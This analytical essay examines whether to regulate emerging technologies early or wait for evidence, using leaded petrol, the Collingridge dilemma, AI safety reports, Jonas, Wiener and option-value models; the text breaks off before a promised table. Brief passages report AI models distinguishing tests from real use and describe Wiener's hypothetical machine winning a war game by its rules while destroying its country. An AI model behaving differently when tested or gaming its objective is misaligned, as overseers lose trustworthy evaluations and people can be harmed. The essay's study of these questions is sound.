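# Foresight and Present Evidence in Governing Powerful New Technologies

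## The choice between acting early and waiting for evidence

People who govern a new technology sometimes have to decide whether to restrict it before it has hurt anyone, and either choice can turn out badly. A regulator might hear from competent scientists that a product now reaching the market may do grave harm, but look for the harm and find none. The regulator can restrict the product because of the warning, or let it spread until someone observes harm or produces strong evidence that it is coming.

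Health officials in the United States faced roughly this choice in the 1920s over leaded petrol. Companies had begun adding a lead compound, tetraethyl lead, to petrol, and workers at the refineries that handled it had died. According to Kovarik's *ETHYL*, General Motors and Standard Oil insisted that the compound was dangerous only in concentrated form at the refinery, not when diluted in petrol. Alice Hamilton of Harvard and Yandell Henderson of Yale thought public health was at stake and wanted the industry to use safer alternatives. The Public Health Service appointed a committee, which found signs of lead in the blood of garage mechanics but never investigated the alternatives. Leaded petrol stayed on sale in America for some sixty years. *Ethyl lead gas history* reports that it had left the American market by 1986 and that Europe had banned it by 2000.

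That was a missed warning, a real danger on which nobody acted in time. Not everyone involved acted in bad faith. Sutton quotes a British researcher, Brian Commins, recalling that his group had measured the lead in street air, found a few micrograms per cubic metre, and saw "no firm evidence" that it was a significant health issue. An official review, the Lawther Report, endorsed that view in 1980. Yet lead had long been known to be poisonous. According to the European Environment Agency, a physician in Nero's army was the first to note its effects on the nerves.

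The opposite mistake is the false alarm, a warning (or a measure that rests on one) about a danger that was not real. False alarms are hard to identify afterwards. Harm may fail to appear because a warning was wrong or because people heeded a correct one, and it is often impossible to tell which. After the reactor failures at Fukushima in 2011, the Japanese authorities evacuated the surrounding communities. The disruption killed roughly fifty ill and elderly people, while projected deaths from radiation are close to zero, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*. But the evacuation is much of the reason so few people received a serious dose, so the low radiation toll does not show that it was a false alarm.

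### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston, gave the problem its best-known form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote that to avoid a technology's bad effects, people must know that it has, or will have, those effects, and must still be able to change it. He thought these two conditions seldom hold together. While a technology is young, people could change it but don't know enough about its consequences to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are apparent, control has become "costly and slow".

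Croy (1996) recast this dilemma as a formal argument in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In his version, society either tries to control a technology by predicting its effects, and fails because the predictions are unreliable, or reacts to the effects as they unfold, and fails because the technology has become hard to change. Collingridge called these the prediction horn and the control horn.

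His example was the car. In 1908, he argued, people could easily have changed how cars were built and used, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution, the lead in the fuel or the drain on oil reserves. Seventy years later, those effects were obvious but very hard to do much about.

The House of Lords (1908) record for 29 July supports the point about prediction. Britain then had about 60,000 cars, and dust troubled the peers most. It spoiled a market gardener's produce at Brentford, smothered roadside cottages, and set the poor against the rich. One peer wanted to forbid drivers to use the horn so that they would have to slow down at corners. He also considered indirect effects, worrying about what the decline of horse-breeding would do to the army. The main speeches do not mention exhaust fumes or oil.

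The early history of the car gives less support to Collingridge's claim that a technology is easy to control while it is new. Control was probably easier in 1908 than it would ever be again, but it was not easy. Parliament had already set a limit of twenty miles an hour, and one of its own supporters admitted that the police could not enforce it on the open road. The car also had organised defenders, even though there were still few cars. Lord Montagu of Beaulieu, the motorists' champion, warned that a harsh new law would hurt the industry's many workers and its investors. The government put off a new law, partly in the hope that delay would bring agreement.

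Early knowledge of a technology is poor largely because its effects come more from how people use it than from the thing itself. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that a young technology is still changing, and that its effects become evident only once companies have deployed it at scale and people have adjusted their lives to it. No inspection of a 1908 car could have revealed a lead additive that came into use in the 1920s. Habit also distorts early judgments. The National Academies, discussing failures of imagination, give the example of people who saw the car as a "horseless carriage" and judged it by what they knew of carriages. They add that an obviously radical invention may be easier to assess because it does not invite that mistake.

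Later control is difficult for several reasons that reinforce one another. Firms have invested in plant that a change of course would make worthless. Other technologies have come to depend on the one in question and would have to change with it, which Collingridge called entrenchment. The benefits of an innovation also tend to be immediate and to go to identifiable people, who will fight for them, while the harms tend to be delayed and spread thinly over everyone. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) draws out other obstacles from Collingridge's work that later writers had neglected. Competition can narrow the options when every rival is perfecting the same design. Scale makes errors slow to correct. Collingridge's examples included nuclear power and the space shuttle, with their long lead times, large units and specialised infrastructure.

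The list also includes expert dogmatism, and the example is again lead. In the 1930s Kehoe was the leading scientific authority on environmental lead, and his findings became the basis for an incorrect threshold for safe exposure. A single dominant expert held back knowledge about lead, whereas the simple version of the dilemma assumes that knowledge improves with time.

The dilemma does not hold as a universal law. *Social Control of Technological Risks* treats its most extreme form as plainly refuted by history, because many new technologies cause harm through old, well-understood mechanisms. A new kind of factory, for example, still burns fuel and produces waste, and chemists understand the effects of both. Croy objects that predictability is a matter of degree, since the consequences of the electric car in 1990 were much easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908. Liebert and Schmidt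 (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, complain that Collingridge is not very specific about what counts as "early" and "late". These objections leave the dilemma as a tendency that is strong for some technologies and weak for others, so a regulator has to work out how strongly it applies to the technology at hand.

### The evidence dilemma

AI policymakers face the same difficulty. After a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, governments commissioned a scientific assessment of general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it, and 96 experts contributed to its first full edition. That edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), describes an "evidence dilemma". Because capabilities advance quickly and unpredictably, policymakers must often weigh risks without a large body of evidence. If they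 act early, their measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait, society may be unprepared, or it may be too late to mitigate the risk.

The difference from Collingridge is mostly speed. The car took decades to become hard to change, whereas student cheating with AI, the example in the 2025 edition, went from negligible to widespread within a year. Writing for that edition itself ended on 5 December 2024, and before the edition came out in January, OpenAI published test results showing that a new model, o3, beat every earlier model on several of the field's hardest tests. Bengio had to add a note at the front telling readers that AI had gained capabilities since the text was written.

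*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) keeps the dilemma but seems to take false alarms somewhat more seriously than the first edition did. It warns that early action might be "ineffective or even harmful", and that policymakers might entrench measures that don't work. Collingridge's point about machines also applies here to rules, since people come to depend on a bad regulation and defend it. The warning about delay is milder, though one shouldn't build too much on the wording of summaries. The new summary speaks of leaving society vulnerable, whereas the previous one said that mitigation might become impossible. The second edition also attributes more of the difficulty to a lack of evidence, because scientists cannot yet reliably test what a model will do in use and developers keep much of what they know to themselves.

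The 2026 edition also dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects to concentrate on "emerging risks" at the frontier of capability, on the grounds that the dilemma is most acute where scientific understanding is weakest. Although the assessment exists to collect evidence, it now openly includes foresight, in the form of forecasts made with the Forecasting Research Institute and four OECD scenarios for 2030 that range from stagnation to accelerating progress.

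Some developers have tried to get around the dilemma by deciding risk by risk whether to act early or wait. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concedes that precautions based on thin evidence are more likely to backfire, but still rejects "observe and mitigate" for severe harms. It proposes research and safeguards now for some risks, and defers the rest until there is more evidence about the capabilities that would make them real. This seems sensible, but it depends on the evidence arriving before the harm, which was already in doubt.

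### Risk and uncertainty

Economists associate the distinction between risk and uncertainty with Frank Knight. A regulator facing risk can list the possible outcomes and estimate how probable each is, whereas one facing uncertainty can't estimate the probabilities and sometimes can't list all the outcomes.

During the 1908 debate, Lord Montagu estimated the risk of motor accidents. He assumed that 60,000 cars and 40,000 motorcycles each ran 100 miles a week, which gave over 500 million miles a year. With about 1,000 accidents, that came to one for every half-million miles. The mileage was a guess, but an insurer could have used the estimate. Nobody in the chamber could have made a similar estimate for leaded exhaust, because there was no leaded fuel yet and so no exposed people or cases to count.

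The risks of AI are more like those of car exhaust than those of car accidents. Bengio found in 2025 that, for many of these risks, the best available methods don't provide the quantitative estimates or guarantees that engineers have in other safety-critical fields.

Collingridge went further than most, holding that people decide about a new technology under ignorance and that trying to calculate their best expected result is hopeless. Croy makes the good point that if the ignorance were complete, there would be no reason to prefer one course of action over another. Even Collingridge's own advice, to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, requires some idea of which mistakes are likely and how bad they would be. In practice, regulators are rarely completely ignorant.

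Uncertainty alone is not enough reason to stop a new technology. The textbook chapter *Experimental Technology & The Principles of Engineering Ethics* compares new technologies with medical experiments, which expose people to "unknown hazards with unknown probabilities". Medicine permits such experiments only if the subjects know what they are agreeing to and there is good reason to expect a real benefit.

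### From observed harm to theoretical argument

Warnings rest on different kinds of support, and the most direct is observed harm, such as the deaths in the refineries. Even then, someone has to infer that the harm will recur or that it will reach other people at lower doses, and the dispute over leaded petrol was entirely about that inference.

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Civil aviation has few fatal failures, so it learns about them partly by meticulously tracking non-fatal ones. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, which had no projected deaths, was a near miss for nuclear power.

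The next source of evidence is the controlled test, in which researchers set up the conditions and observe what happens. In 2025 several AI companies added safeguards to new models because their tests, which did not require anyone to build a weapon, could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. But test conditions differ from real use, and with AI the gap has been growing. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a reassuring result is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be.

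A measured trend supports a warning by showing where things are heading. The same edition reported that coding agents could reliably finish some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before, and later models have far exceeded that. The trend was real, but it was a trend in ability, and it takes further argument to show that harm will follow. A warning based on a model or simulation, such as the OECD's scenarios, relies more heavily on argument because the result depends on assumptions that someone chose.

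Theoretical argument is the furthest from direct evidence. People predict a certain harm from general principles, without having observed it or anything close to it. Much of the case that people might lose control of future AI systems began as theoretical argument, and part of it still is, although laboratory studies now support some of its steps. Experts who looked at the same material in 2025 disagreed over whether such dangers were decades or a few years away.

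Present evidence is what people have already observed, and foresight is reasoned judgement about what has not yet happened. Almost every real warning draws on both. Hamilton and Henderson could point to workers' deaths and a long medical record of lead poisoning, but they had to reason from that evidence to the risk for motorists and passers-by.

The ranking also has exceptions. An inference from well-established chemistry can deserve more trust than a badly designed test, and measurements of street air, which look like hard evidence, misled competent people in Britain about lead. So a demand to "wait for evidence" is unclear until the person making it specifies the weakest evidence they would act on.

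### The steps of the decision

Put in order, the decision looks something like this.

1. State the warning exactly: what harm, by what mechanism, to whom and by when. Then ask who is competent to judge each part, since knowing how a device works and knowing what people will do with it are different skills.
2. Compare the cost of a false alarm with the cost of a missed warning, including how much harder the technology will be to change after a delay. The precautionary principle, on which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious harm, is one answer at this step.
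3. Place each part of the warning on the range from observed harm to theoretical argument. Where it rests on forecasts, check how well similar forecasts have done.
4. Find out whether better evidence could arrive in time, and who holds it. Often the developer does. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly asks policymakers to set up reporting by frontier developers that generates evidence.
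5. Choose a measure, preferring one that does little damage if the warning turns out to be wrong.
6. If the choice is to wait, name now the finding that will end the wait, and who must then do what. Without such a trigger, waiting can go on for as long as it did with lead.
7. Check that the responsible institution can act within the time the danger allows. Technology often changes faster than the law does (the pacing problem), and if a working measure would take three years to put in place and the harm could arrive in one, the regulator has to start before the evidence is in.

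## Whether foresight matters more than technical knowledge

A regulator who has to start before the evidence is in needs some idea of what the technology will do. The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that even the people who build it would not know enough to predict this. He made his case in a 1972 lecture and again in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984.

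According to Jonas's *Technology and Responsibility* (1972), morality required little foresight for most of history. Rules such as "love thy neighbor" concerned people who were alive at the same time and usually close by. The effects of an act appeared quickly, anyone of good will could judge them, and nobody blamed a person for the remote consequences of a well-meant deed. Jonas thought modern technology had ended these conditions.

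### Jonas's argument

His reasoning runs roughly as follows.

1. Modern technology has effects that reach far across the earth and far into the future, even when people use it for some purpose close at hand.
2. These effects accumulate, and some are irreversible, so each generation acts in a situation that earlier technology has already changed.
3. Past experience is therefore a poor guide. In unprecedented situations, Jonas wrote, its lessons are "powerless".
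4. People are responsible for what their power does, so they have a duty to foresee its effects, with knowledge on the same scale as the power.
5. They can't fully meet that duty, because "predictive knowledge falls behind the technical knowledge" that gives them the power.
6. They therefore have a further duty to admit their ignorance, and to treat it as a reason for restraint.

The third premise is too strong, since new technologies often do harm in familiar ways, as leaded petrol did. Jonas's own main example also counts against it. He wrote that nobody suspected how vulnerable nature was to technology until the damage began to show, so people did learn from experience, but they learned late. The rest of the argument works just as well with this weaker premise, which brings it close to Collingridge's.

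In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, Jonas turned the last step into a rule for choosing between forecasts, which he called the heuristics of fear. Where a technology might do irreparable harm, decision-makers should give the bad forecast more weight than the good one, even if they don't think it more likely. People can usually do without a benefit or get it later, but they can't undo the end of humanity. Jonas held that nobody may endanger humanity's continued existence, and he addressed this duty to governments more than to individuals. He also doubted that existing governments could meet it, because they answer to present interests and the unborn have no political representation.

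A review of the book, *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, in the Claremont Review of Books, quotes Hans Jonas's remark that the prophecy of doom "is made to avert its coming", so it would be unjust to mock the alarmists if things went well. This is fair to people whose warnings worked, but it also excuses people who raised false alarms.

A more serious problem is that nearly every choice has a worst case, including holding back. A government that gave up nuclear power for fear of accidents might burn more coal, and the worst case for coal is a badly overheated planet. The government can't use Jonas's rule to choose between them without estimating how likely each disaster is. Jonas could reply that he meant the rule only for threats to human survival. That makes it more plausible, but someone still has to judge which of those threats are real, and that usually requires a specialist.

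### A strong and a weak version

The claim that foresight matters more than technical knowledge can mean two things. The strong reading is that people can foresee enough to guide policy without knowing much about the technology. The weak reading, which is all Jonas's argument requires, is that technical knowledge alone isn't enough to predict what a technology will do to society.

Global warming is evidence against the strong thesis. *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955) is an essay for *Fortune* magazine by John von Neumann, a mathematician whose computer had helped to build the hydrogen bomb and who sat on the Atomic Energy Commission. He wrote that carbon dioxide from coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit, and that another fifteen degrees would probably melt the ice of Greenland and Antarctica. He needed the physics of how the atmosphere holds heat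 and an estimate of how much fuel industry had burned, and nobody could have reached the same conclusions just by thinking hard about society. Fabius Maximus' *One of humanity’s greatest minds shows us the 21st century* (2018), a blog post that reprints most of the essay with comments, dates general awareness of the threat to a 1965 report by President Johnson's science advisers.

Forecasting a technology's own progress takes expertise too. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener mentions friends who expected a machine to play master-level chess within 10 to 25 years. Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, but he declined to make his own forecast because he was no chess expert. According to an annotation on the website Fermat's Library, a machine reached that level roughly 23 years after he wrote.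 One correct forecast with so wide a range is little evidence of how accurate such forecasts are in general. Still, his friends could give a range, which most people in 1960 had no basis for doing.

The weak thesis does better, and the computer is a good test of it because von Neumann knew the machine as well as anyone alive. He expected computers to control industrial processes, to plan logistics and economies, and to serve "many other purposes" that nobody had yet automated. He was right, and Fabius Maximus calls this a good summary of the following decades. But the essay doesn't mention people using computers to talk to friends, find a spouse or follow the news. The omission is weak evidence, particularly since he was looking only as far as 1980. Yet he didn't think he could have done much better. He wrote that technology's effects on political and social relationships can't be predicted,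 and that most "first guesses" about them are wrong.

Experts may have missed the social effects, but that doesn't show that anyone else could have seen them. In *Foresight and anticipatory governance* (2009), Leon Fuerth, a former national security adviser to Vice President Al Gore, offered a social forecast as an example of seeing a whole system at once. He wrote that the spread of mobile phones in China was building towards a point where spontaneous public organisation would outrun the government's control of information and political action. So far the government has kept control, and it uses the same phones to watch people. Fuerth knew politics well, but his example leaves out the partly technical point that whoever runs a phone network can filter the messages and locate the users.

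Von Neumann also made forecasts that failed. He thought energy might be free within a few decades, "just like the unmetered air", and that people would probably be intervening in the climate on a vast scale by then. He understood nuclear reactions very well, but the price of electricity also depends on builders, regulators and lenders, so even a forecast that looks purely technical can fail for social reasons.

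Foresight does not matter more than technical knowledge, because people need technical knowledge, along with other kinds, to foresee what a technology will do. But the builders' expertise may not be the kind that matters most. In the dispute over leaded petrol, the important question was how lead affects the body, and Alice Hamilton knew more about that than the engineers who put it in the fuel.

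### Day-to-day judgement

Although he foresaw so much, von Neumann drew a very different practical conclusion from Jonas. He thought industrial society had always absorbed the strains of new technology by spreading over more territory, and that it was now running out of room. He called the obvious remedy, prohibiting the most dangerous inventions, a "pseudosolution". Useful and harmful techniques are too closely related to separate for long, and he pointed out that attempts to keep military science secret succeed for perhaps five years. A ban would have to hold everywhere, because anyone who broke it might gain a military advantage. But an authority strong enough to enforce it everywhere could exist only after nations had settled their quarrels. He also found it hard to imagine an industrial civilisation accepting such restraint unless the feared disasters had already happened.

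John von Neumann saw "a long sequence of small, correct decisions" as the remaining safeguard. In his closing words, reprinted by the Institute for Advanced Study in *Of Historical Note*, he says it would be unreasonable to ask for a complete recipe in advance and names only the human qualities required: "patience, flexibility, intelligence".

There is a good argument for this. If most first guesses about social effects are wrong, a government that commits itself to one has probably chosen a wrong one, while a government that decides as it goes can correct itself. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky later argued for resilience on similar grounds. Von Neumann distrusted grand plans based on forecasts, but he wasn't against looking ahead, and he told his readers that they had to think about the problems of later decades.

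Von Neumann was probably too pessimistic about restraint. Fabius Maximus notes that nuclear weapons have spread less than people in the 1950s expected, and this happened without the kind of world authority von Neumann thought necessary. The bigger problem is that day-to-day judgement works only if people can see that a decision was wrong while they can still change it. Von Neumann described a case where they could not, writing that in nuclear warfare even minor inventions might prove decisive before anyone could devise a countermeasure.

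Wiener generalized this difficulty into a warning that people may lose control of a machine even if they made it and can step in at any time, contrary to what many assumed. He agreed that people could perhaps understand any machine eventually, but possibly not until long after it had finished its task. A driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall, however good the brakes are. Control takes information as well as power. A patient with locomotor ataxia has healthy muscles but can't stand, because he can't sense his body's position. Similarly, the owner of an automatic bottle factory set for maximum output might go bankrupt before learning that he should have stopped it six months earlier.

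Machines that learn make this worse. Wiener reported that draughts-playing programs could beat the person who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of practice, using tactics that person might not have foreseen. He then imagined such a machine in charge of a nuclear war. It would have to learn from war games, because fighting enough real nuclear wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might choose a strategy that won by those rules but led to the country's destruction. So people need to be sure of the purpose they give such a machine before they start it.

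This answers von Neumann only where events move too fast for people to correct their mistakes. When mistakes show up early and are easy to reverse, small decisions are still the better method, and a government that tries to foresee everything wastes its effort. Wiener's warning doesn't support the strong thesis either, because it drew on his technical knowledge of feedback, which he understood better than almost anyone. He urged people to use their full imagination to consider where new powers might lead, but he conceded that such foresight is difficult and only partly achievable, and he offered no method for telling a sound warning from a fantasy.

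### When an "if" turns into a "then"

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann thinks much of what passes for foresight is fantasy. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) examined the ethical debate about nanotechnology, which deals with matter at the scale of molecules, and repeatedly found the same error in reasoning. People start with something that might be possible, conclude that its consequences demand attention now, and stop asking whether it is possible. For example, they argue that if machines could ever read thoughts, such machines would threaten privacy, so people must prepare to protect the privacy of thought.

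Nordmann's clearest example is the conquest of ageing. It is reasonable to say that if people could abolish ageing, withholding the treatment might amount to murder. Some enthusiasts drop the "if" and treat anyone who doubts the research as an accomplice to murder, however remote its chance of success. Nordmann found several habits that make this mistake easier. Some writers extend a steep curve into the future and treat the result as nearly certain. Others present radical changes to the human body as more of the same, on the grounds that clothes and plumbing also improved people's lives. Still others reverse the burden of proof and expect sceptics to show that something won't happen.

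Nordmann called ethical concern a scarce resource that is squandered on distant futures, and *Mind the gap revisited* (Nordmann and Rip, 2009) gave a concrete example. In 2003, three researchers in Toronto had warned that the ethics of nanotechnology was lagging behind the science. By 2009 the field had its own journal, at least ten books and more than a hundred papers, but Nordmann and Rip argued that much of this work was about things like mind-reading devices. Meanwhile, doctors were already treating Parkinson's disease with electrodes deep in the brain, a technique that can also alter moods and even personalities, and the same ethicists mostly overlooked it. Nordmann and Rip didn't count how many papers were speculative, so it is uncertain how much attention speculation drew away from existing technologies, but their example is a good one.

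Jonas is open to the same charge. In part of his 1972 lecture, he considered what would happen if people abolished death. He concluded that they would have to abolish birth as well, and wondered what a world without young people would lose. He said he was not predicting anything, and that the mere promise of longer life raised questions nobody had needed to ask before. More than fifty years later, death has not been abolished, and Nordmann could fairly ask what other subjects Jonas might have discussed instead.

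Nordmann does accept some foresight. He contrasts the nanotechnology debate with the debate over global warming, in which people first satisfied themselves that the trend was real, without assuming any scientific breakthrough, and then looked for ways to slow it. He notes that nobody was calling for an ethics of life under water. His test, in effect, is whether anything in the present supports the "if". The test is useful, and Wiener's warning passes it, because programs that learned to beat their makers already existed when Wiener wrote.

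The test is harder to apply than it sounds, as two of Nordmann's own examples show. One came from the draft minutes of a workshop on linking brains to computers. Paralysed patients could send 2 bits of information a minute in 2002 and 40 about four years later. According to the minutes, similar progress might bring the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann doubted that any such trend existed, partly because a thought has a meaning and may not be something instruments can find in a single brain. The date was too early, but by 2023 experimental implants could turn a paralysed person's attempted speech into text at roughly half the speed of conversation. The implants decoded the movements the person was trying to make rather than the thought, which avoided the problem Nordmann had raised.

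The other example was artificial intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had written in 2006 that picturing 2050 without human-level AI would be a big assumption, so people should consider the possibility. Nordmann answered that being unable to rule something out is no evidence for it, and he called the prospect "incredible". He was right about the logic, but his judgement of AI looks poor in hindsight. More than twenty years before 2050, AI systems already match specialists at a good deal of intellectual work. Anyone who took his advice in 2007 would have put off thinking about human-level AI.

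Anyone who calls an "if" incredible is making a forecast, and needs technical knowledge to make it just as much as the enthusiast does. Roache (2008), in *Ethics, speculation, and values*, went further, calling the whole issue of speculation a "red herring" and arguing that a ban on speculative scenarios would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important ethical work. The philosopher Armin Grunwald took a middle position, in which speculation has a place if someone examines what its claims about the future rest on. He wouldn't call the result applied ethics, and regulators should probably be similarly cautious, because exploring a remote possibility can be worthwhile without being a reason to regulate yet.

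### Anticipatory governance

Some people who work on policy have tried to stop relying on single forecasts. They treat foresight as a capacity that a government or society can practise, and call the result anticipatory governance. Fuerth distinguishes foresight from vision, a fixed picture of the future whose holder tends to resent alternatives. People practising foresight keep several possible futures in mind, treat the assumptions behind each as provisional, and use these futures to rehearse decisions before mistakes become irrevocable.

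Fuerth thinks the skill draws on a sense of which past forces are still at work, an awareness of one's own biases, a view of how the parts of a system affect one another, and an intuition for what may be coming, which he admits nobody can teach. He proposes four components to make such a skill useful to a government.

- **A foresight system** collects weak signals, meaning faint early signs of change, and turns them into alternative scenarios. Its tools include computer models and Delphi surveys, in which experts answer, see one another's answers and then revise their own. Analysts need a protected space in which they can tell officials unwelcome things.
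- **A link to policy** puts this work in front of the people who decide. Fuerth suggests task forces built around a mission, because problems that cross departmental boundaries otherwise belong to nobody.
- **A feedback system** checks whether policies are working. Every policy that goes to the president would carry a list of information to monitor, indicators of performance set beforehand, and a schedule of audits by independent teams.
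- **An open-minded culture** keeps the other three alive. Governments could encourage it by promoting officials who work across departments and by reforming security clearances.

The feedback system probably matters most, because it lets a government act on a forecast and find out reasonably soon whether the forecast was wrong. This combines Jonas's duty to look ahead with von Neumann's small corrections, but the system can't help when the damage happens before the audit.

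A second version was developed for nanotechnology and looks beyond government. *Anticipatory Governance of Nanotechnology* (Barben, Fisher and colleagues, 2008) builds it from foresight, engagement and integration. Engagement brings members of the public into the discussion while a technology is still being developed. Integration has social scientists work alongside natural scientists, so that questions about purpose come up in the laboratory, before the product is on sale. *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (Guston, 2014) defines the whole as "a broad-based capacity extended through society" to manage emerging technologies while people still can. The last condition restates the Collingridge dilemma, and the hope is that many people who are used to thinking ahead will notice trouble sooner than a single regulator would.

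There is little evidence that foresight in government works, and some of its supporters have been frank about their doubts. Fuerth reported that the long-range forecasts of the US National Intelligence Council, which can involve hundreds of scholars over several years, seemed to have had little impact on officials' thinking. He was writing during the financial crisis, which he called an unanticipated event that ended an epoch, and it led him to ask what foresight had to offer beyond the advice to expect surprises. Singapore and Finland had gone further than most countries. Singapore had a scanning programme across its whole government, and Finland had a parliamentary Committee for the Future, which comes close to the lobby for future generations that Jonas found missing. But a country can have such a body without it changing many decisions.

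More recently, Brundage (2019) tried scenario planning, expert surveys and formal models on AI in *Responsible Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a dissertation that Guston supervised. A scenario workshop in 2017 helped participants separate questions about the future that they had been conflating. Brundage used models to examine whether an AI "arms race" is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, or a Stag Hunt, in which each would rather cooperate if it trusted the other to do the same. The difference matters for policy because building trust may be enough in a Stag Hunt. Participants found the exercises useful, but that doesn't show that they improved policy. Brundage also described work closer to a real decision, in which he and others tried to foresee good and bad uses of the language model GPT-2 before its developer, OpenAI, settled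 how to publish it.

He judged AI governance as a whole to be poor. He found that efforts at anticipation were underdeveloped and that the response to concerns people had raised was minimal. More foresight would not have improved the response to concerns that had already been raised.

Guston claims only that anticipatory governance can help steer technology towards humane ends. That modesty is sensible, but it makes the approach hard to test, because a failed prediction doesn't count against people who say they never made one. Yet no government can prepare for every scenario, and when it spends money on one rather than another, it is judging which is likelier or worse. Officials could write that judgement down, with the indicators Fuerth recommends, and check later whether they were right.

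## Comparing the cost of acting now with the cost of waiting

Once officials have written down how likely they think a danger is, they must still decide whether it is likely enough to act on. That depends on how much harm would come from acting needlessly or waiting too long, and on the chance of correcting either mistake later, which people often leave out.

### An illustration with invented numbers

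The numbers in this example are made up. Suppose a danger is real with probability p, and would cause a loss of 100 if it is real and nobody acts. A government can adopt a measure now for 4 that removes 80% of the loss. Acting now therefore costs 4, plus another 20 if the danger is real, so its expected cost is 4 + 20p.

Waiting costs nothing if the danger isn't real. If it is real, which has probability p, then with probability w a warning comes and the government acts on it in time. The late measure costs 8, because people have to undo things they have already built, but it still removes 80% of the loss of 100, so the total cost is 28. If no warning comes or the government doesn't act in time, the full 100 is lost. The expected cost of waiting is therefore p × (28w + 100(1 − w)), or p(100 − 72w).

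The two choices cost the same when 4 + 20p = p(100 − 72w), which gives

p = 4 / (80 − 72w).

The government should act now above that probability and wait below it. The threshold is 5% if there is no chance of a timely response (w = 0), about 9% if there is an even chance, and about 26% if there is a 90% chance.

Two governments can agree about the danger and still be right to choose differently. Suppose both put p at 10%, and acting now costs each of them 6. If one has a 50% chance of responding in time, waiting costs it 6.4, so it should act now. If the other has a 90% chance, waiting costs it about 3.5, so it should wait.

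How long a government should wait also depends on its ability to respond. At p = 10%, waiting costs less only while w stays above about 56%. Suppose w falls as people come to depend on the technology, as the Collingridge dilemma describes. If it starts at 90% and falls by ten points a year, and nothing else changes, the government should act during the fourth year even if it has seen no harm by then.

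For w to be high, the danger has to be likely to give a usable warning, and someone has to be likely to act on it in time. With leaded petrol, the warning came in the 1920s and the response took some sixty years. If a danger has a 90% chance of giving a usable warning but the government acts in time on only half of such warnings, w is 45%, and even perfect detection would raise it only to 50%. Improving the chance of a timely response depends mostly on preparing institutions beforehand.

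### The value of keeping a choice open

In the model, the only reason to wait is that the danger may not be real. Economists have a more general reason to wait, which is that people can't use what they learn later to change a decision they can't undo. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) applied this idea to the environment, using the example of a virgin redwood forest that the authorities could either keep for recreation or open to clear-cut logging. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein retells the example in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008).

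Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the timber is worth 10 and the standing forest will turn out to be worth either 18 or nothing, with equal chances. The forest is worth 9 on average, so logging now looks better. But if the authorities could find out the forest's value by waiting a year, they would keep it if it was worth 18 and log it for 10 if it was worth nothing, for an average of 14. Waiting is therefore better unless the delay costs more than 4. The extra 4 that comes from keeping both choices open is called option value.

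Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached the same result using the example of a plan to build a ring road around Paris through public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that this effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but fails when people are very reluctant to shift consumption from one period to another.

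Fisher later listed three conditions for option value: people are uncertain about future costs and benefits, they can expect to learn more over time, and at least one of the choices is irreversible. New technologies often meet all three, but they are harder than a forest because some of the learning comes only from using them. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a technology that a firm can scale up but never scale back. Scaling up teaches people about the technology's effects but may leave them stuck with a dangerous one, whereas waiting is safer but delays the gains. The firm may also be too eager to scale up, because it doesn't bear all of the harm or because it collects an unusually large share of the gains. In their model, the rule with the best worst-case result is a cap on how fast the firm may scale up, which the regulator changes as evidence comes in. In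 the proof, they assume that the regulator can enforce the cap.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) found that gradual adoption is best when society learns about the risks over time. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly.

Waiting has option value only if the person waiting can later act on what they learn. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of when firms should adopt AI, repeats a warning from the management scholars Adner and Levinthal that many delays are not options. An option requires a credible right to act later, a limit on losses in the meantime, and a real decision still to come. A government that postpones a rule without collecting evidence, or without the legal power to act on it, therefore gains no option value from the delay.

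Whether to act now or wait also depends on how fast people learn. In a stylised climate model in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be best if scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but acting early is better if they learn slowly and the climate may soon pass a tipping point.

### Irreversible harm and irreversible rules

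People usually bring up irreversibility to argue for early action. The judge Richard Posner argued that because greenhouse gases stay in the air for so long, modest cuts now preserve the option to slow climate change more cheaply later. Sunstein agrees, but thinks Posner overlooks that spending on early action can be irreversible too. A power company that replaces its plant to meet a new rule can't get the money back if the rule turns out to be pointless. In the abstract, option value doesn't favour either acting early or waiting.

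The model can include both effects. In the first case, suppose the harm is permanent and this doubles the loss from 100 to 200. In the second, suppose instead that the early measure is hard to repeal because firms have built their businesses around it. If the danger turns out not to be real, the country loses another 6 by keeping a useless rule. If the danger is real, there is no extra loss, because the country wants to keep the rule anyway. The table gives the probability of danger above which acting now costs less than waiting.

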